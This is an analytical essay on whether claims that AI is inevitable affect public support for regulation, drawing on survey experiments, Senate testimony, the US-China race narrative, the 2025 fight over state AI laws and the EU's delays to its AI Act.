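In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing by a certain date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), support for policies such as retraining and a basic income hardly changed. The university's summary is inconsistent about worry. It reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, perhaps because it seemed more believable.

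The result suggests that a warning of imminent upheaval neither spurs people to act nor discourages them from acting. But a date less than three years away may have sounded absurd in March 2024, when AI models could do far less than they can now. People who have since watched software take over part of their work might respond differently.

Good news about AI might weaken support for regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans short texts about either the energy AI can save or the electricity it consumes. On scales from −100 to 100, the positive text raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Support for regulating AI companies changed much less. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2.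 The 4.2-point drop could easily be chance, although the abstract presents it as a finding.

Support for subsidies rose by a larger 15.4 points after people read the positive text. But the text was about saving energy in buildings, and the question was about subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling. The result shows that people are more willing to pay for a product after reading about its benefits, but it does not show that they will let employers do as they like.

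A survey from November 2023 gives a better idea of how expectations about work relate to policy. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what happens to profits, prices, product quality, skills, pay and hiring when a firm adopts generative AI. They sorted the answers into four typical patterns:

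- 37.5% expected AI to replace workers' skills and harm consumers while firms profited.
- 33.5% expected it to make workers better at their jobs, though many of them still expected less hiring.
- 17% didn't know.
- 12% expected it to make little difference.

People who expected replacement were more likely than the second group to favour taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, and less keen on education and retraining. Again, people who foresaw replacement mostly wanted to slow it down rather than resign themselves to it. These are correlations, and both the expectations and the policy preferences may come from something else, such as a general distrust of business. Telling some respondents about AI's possible benefits for different kinds of workers hardly changed what they expected.

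The voting patterns also don't suggest that only one side of politics will take up the issue. Compared with people who expected AI to help workers, Americans who expected it to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadians who expected this were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democrats in 2021.

### Nobody has tested inevitability itself

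These experiments vary what participants are told about whether AI will destroy jobs, when it will arrive or what good it will do, but not what they are told about whether anyone can change the outcome. A person can believe that AI will destroy millions of jobs and also believe that a law could prevent it.

A direct test would give all participants the same forecast, such as that insurers will cut 60 of every 100 claims handlers by 2030. Half would also read that this will happen whatever governments do, and the other half that it will happen unless parliament requires a person to decide each claim. If fewer people in the first half then supported such a law, or signed a real petition for it, the difference would be due to the talk of inevitability. No published experiment appears to have done this.

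The closest work comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. Its researchers showed short messages to 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). They asked, among other things, how confident people were that the government, companies or society as a whole could reduce bias in AI, which is close to asking whether people feel they have a choice. But none of the messages described AI's course as fixed. They differed in how they defined AI, assigned responsibility for it and described the values at stake, and most concerned bias rather than jobs.

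The institute's advice goes further than these tests. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tells campaigners to separate AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The evidence for such a change, reported in the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), comes from interviews and focus groups. After hearing that AI isn't conscious, participants stopped describing it as a force taking over society and began describing it as a technology that people control. The focus groups had only 36 members, and people in a group tend to follow each other, so the idea is promising but the effect isn't established.

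In a University of Vienna press release, Granulo similarly proposes telling people that AI's effect on work "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. His experiments imply that beliefs about AI and jobs can change, but no participant read that message.

### Do people come to accept what seems certain?

Psychologists have studied a related question outside AI. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people before the 2000 American presidential election and gave them different estimates of each candidate's chances. Democrats and Republicans viewed the opposing candidate more favourably when he seemed more likely to win, and their own less favourably when he seemed likely to lose. People without a party showed no such pattern. The psychologists found a similar pattern among students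 who were told that a change in tuition fees was more or less likely.

If this applies to AI, the people with the most at stake would change their opinions the most. A claims handler who thought automation was certain might console herself by finding advantages in it, such as an end to dull files, while someone in a safe job would have no need to do so.

But expecting a change seems to have less effect than living with it. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared attitudes in the days just before and after three expected changes: San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, Ontario's ban on smoking in places such as parks and restaurant patios, and Donald Trump's inauguration. People tried harder to justify each change once it had taken effect. By analogy, opposition to workplace AI might fade more after employers install it than after executives predict it. That would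 give opponents a reason to act early, as technological momentum also does.

Another experiment suggests that talk of inevitability could backfire. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, asked people about lower speed limits. Those who heard that the new limits were definitely coming viewed them more favourably than people who heard nothing about it. Those who heard that the limits would probably come, but might not, viewed them less favourably. Apparently, people accept a restriction when it is certain but resent it when they might still avoid it. Most forecasts about AI leave room for doubt, and rival experts publicly contradict them, so they may resemble the second case more.

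These findings are only indirect evidence about a dispute over jobs. No prediction about AI can be as certain as a law with a start date, and accepting a smoking ban is much easier than accepting unemployment. Researchers have also often failed to reproduce the results of small psychology experiments from the 2000s and early 2010s. The findings are a reason to run the missing experiment on AI, but they don't establish what it would show.

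Outside the laboratory, there is little sign that people have widely resigned themselves to AI. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT. But they had unions, and resignation may be more common among people who have no organised way to object.

### What senators heard about the genie

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI and national sovereignty, points out that policy documents are better evidence of what officials intended than of what happened as a result. They are even weaker evidence of why officials made a decision, because politicians choose the arguments they think will persuade.

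In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. By her account, witnesses from the technology industry repeatedly described AI's development as unstoppable, and senators took up the idea. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told them that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

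The order of events doesn't quite fit that account, because Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Booker may have heard the phrase from other executives, but it is also an old cliché. The hearings show that senators and executives shared a way of talking about AI, but it is less clear who learned it from whom.

The idea also probably did not stop senators from wanting to regulate. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, apparently thought that a pause in AI development was unrealistic but that regulation was urgent. He said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this as a sign that belief in inevitability led him to rule out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. But Blumenthal went on to compare AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds like a complaint about missing rules. In September 2023 he and the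 Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies developing advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body.

The proposal didn't become law in that Congress. A general sense that AI can't be stopped may have contributed, but Congress passes few laws on technology of any kind, so many other factors may have too.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines an executive's essay that presents thousands of years of discovery as a steady build-up to AI, and argues that this kind of history makes AI look like the natural end point of human effort. That seems a fair reading of the essay's style, but it is not evidence of how the essay affects readers. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that people on several sides treat AI's course as fixed. Those who fear human extinction want centralised control, enthusiasts for rapid progress reject regulation, and some critics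 of the industry consider reform futile. If all three groups share this belief, something else must explain why their positions on policy differ.

### The race with China

Government officials often present the inevitability claim as a race. They argue that if the United States holds back, China will go ahead anyway, so restraint would change who leads in AI without preventing AI. This argument uses Dafoe's mechanism of military and economic competition as a reason not to hold back.

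In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine traces the idea to two matches of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol while more than 200 million people watched. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, where the authorities banned live coverage. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans into a space programme.

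American writers and officials then took up the comparison. In 2018 Wired magazine published an article about an "AI Cold War", and Congress set up a commission on AI and national security, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the country was unprepared and recommended large subsidies for domestic chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion.

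Boine argues that the story was partly self-fulfilling. China's plan didn't mention the United States, and many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, starting with Canada. But Americans treated the Chinese plan as a challenge and tried to contain China's progress, which gave China a stronger reason to become self-reliant and compete.

The sequence of events is well documented, but each causal step has other possible explanations. China had created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and a three-year action plan for AI in May 2016, so it was pursuing both goals before Americans spoke of a cold war. The 2017 plan also described AI as a new focus of international competition, though it named no opponent. In the United States, a chip shortage had halted car factories during the pandemic, and members of Congress wanted new plants in their states. The country also relied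 heavily on one Taiwanese manufacturer, 110 miles from mainland China, for its most advanced chips, which would have been a strategic risk whatever metaphor people used. The story of a race probably added urgency and made cooperation look naive, but it is unlikely to have created the rivalry.

Even if the AI race between the US and China is real, it justifies less than people who invoke it often claim. The race is mainly over who develops the most capable models and who uses them in war. If an American law required a person to approve every rejection of an insurance claim, insurers would pay for some extra staff, but Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's research would be no worse, and Chinese insurers would not take over American policies. Opponents of such a law who cite the race would have to explain how the law would slow American developers, for example by shrinking the market that pays for their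 research.

China's conduct also counts against the idea that a country can't regulate AI without falling behind its competitors. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities, and its labour arbitrators have ruled against an employer that dismissed a worker because AI could do his job. In the Senate hearings, Dally spoke of preserving the American lead over China, while Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, urged senators not to copy China's heavy state regulation. If China regulates heavily and still threatens to win, regulation can't slow a country as much as some of these arguments imply.

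### The attempt to override state AI laws

The race argument had a clearer test in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop American states from regulating AI. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

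Senators had heard the argument about China many times, and nearly all of them still voted against the ban. The House passed the bill containing the ban by 215 votes to 214, but that isn't evidence that the argument persuaded members. The bill was mostly about taxes and spending, and at least one member who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it.

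Other concerns explain the Senate's vote better. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the move to remove the ban after a compromise with Cruz collapsed. She wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians. Republican control of both chambers helps explain how far the proposal got, but not why Republican senators then voted it down.

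An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy, which American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still depended on judges or Congress.

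Lobbying is an obvious rival explanation for why the idea persists. Technology companies and investors had a strong interest in a single, lighter set of rules, because following dozens of different state laws is expensive. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured such rules. These backers would have wanted the rules even if China had no AI industry. The race with China was a more appealing public argument than lower compliance costs, although many of them surely believed it too.

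The claim that AI is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the argument that state laws must be overridden because they would slow AI down, since that argument assumes laws can slow it down. A weaker claim, that laws in one country would give another the lead, avoids this problem. It should be judged separately for each law, because the answer for a rule about disclosing chatbots to children will differ from the answer for a limit on training new models.

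### Europe's second thoughts

The European Union adopted the most ambitious AI law of any large economy and then began to delay it. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Most of its rules for high-risk systems, which include software that employers use to screen job applicants, allocate tasks or decide on dismissals, were due to apply from August 2026.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the latest.

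The Commission had ordinary reasons to act, although someone who thinks claims of inevitability are powerful could say that Europe had accepted it must keep up. The bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind schedule, so companies would have had to obey the rules before they had detailed instructions on how to do so. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that Europe's economy was falling behind America's and that its digital rules were part of the problem. The American government was also pressing the EU to loosen those rules.

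Worries about growth and claims of inevitability both involve a fear of being left behind, but they lead to different policies. An official who thought AI would spread regardless would have no reason to expect easing the rules to speed it up. The Commission proposed delaying these rules by up to 16 months and kept most of the law, which suggests that it was weighing trade-offs and thought it had a choice.

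### Who benefits from saying there is a choice?

Inevitability claims help people who sell AI or use it to cut staff. An executive who says competition forced her to dismiss 1,000 people takes less of the blame than one who says she chose to. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the supposed race with China helps those companies win public support and portray regulation as an obstacle to innovation.

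*Automating Public Services* (2022), a report from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, documents 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries paused or cancelled, often because the systems didn't work well or because people had challenged them in court or in the press. These cases show that governments can reverse adoption, but not how often they do, because the researchers looked for cancelled systems and didn't count the ones that survived.

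Describing AI adoption as a choice also serves interests. Campaigners need supporters to believe that campaigning works, and politicians who promise to control AI need voters to believe that this is possible. The FrameWorks Institute openly includes building support for regulation among the aims of its advice. It recommends describing AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, with people involved at every stage, partly because this calms fears that AI will take over. Its researchers ran their survey experiments before April 2023. The description fits less well for an agent that can work for many hours without supervision, and campaigners who keep using the description may make people feel more in control than they are.

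Either side could still be right. If a forecast of rapid adoption is true, people are better off hearing it. A 20-year-old choosing between careers needs to know that AI can already complete long software tasks. A government that expects many office workers to lose their jobs can expand retraining and unemployment insurance beforehand. If critics of inevitability persuade people that little needs to change, they could do more harm than the executives they criticise.

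So far, though, there is little evidence that forecasts make people prepare. The dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment barely affected support for retraining. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey. People may respond more to a forecast about their own occupation than to one about the economy.

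Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts of a hurricane's path, can also affect what they predict, because their audience includes the managers who will decide on layoffs and the legislators who could restrict them. If insurers hear that all their rivals will automate by 2030, some will automate sooner for that reason, as Fisher and Severini's argument implies, and the forecast will look better founded than it was.

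A forecaster can allow for people's responses to a prediction by stating what it assumes. For example, claims handlers can use a forecast that insurers will probably automate most routine cases by 2030 under present laws and prices, because they can then learn to investigate fraud, press for a staffing rule, or do both. If the forecaster adds that no rule could make any difference, she is also predicting how handlers, insurers and legislators will respond, and she has much less evidence for that than for what the software can do.
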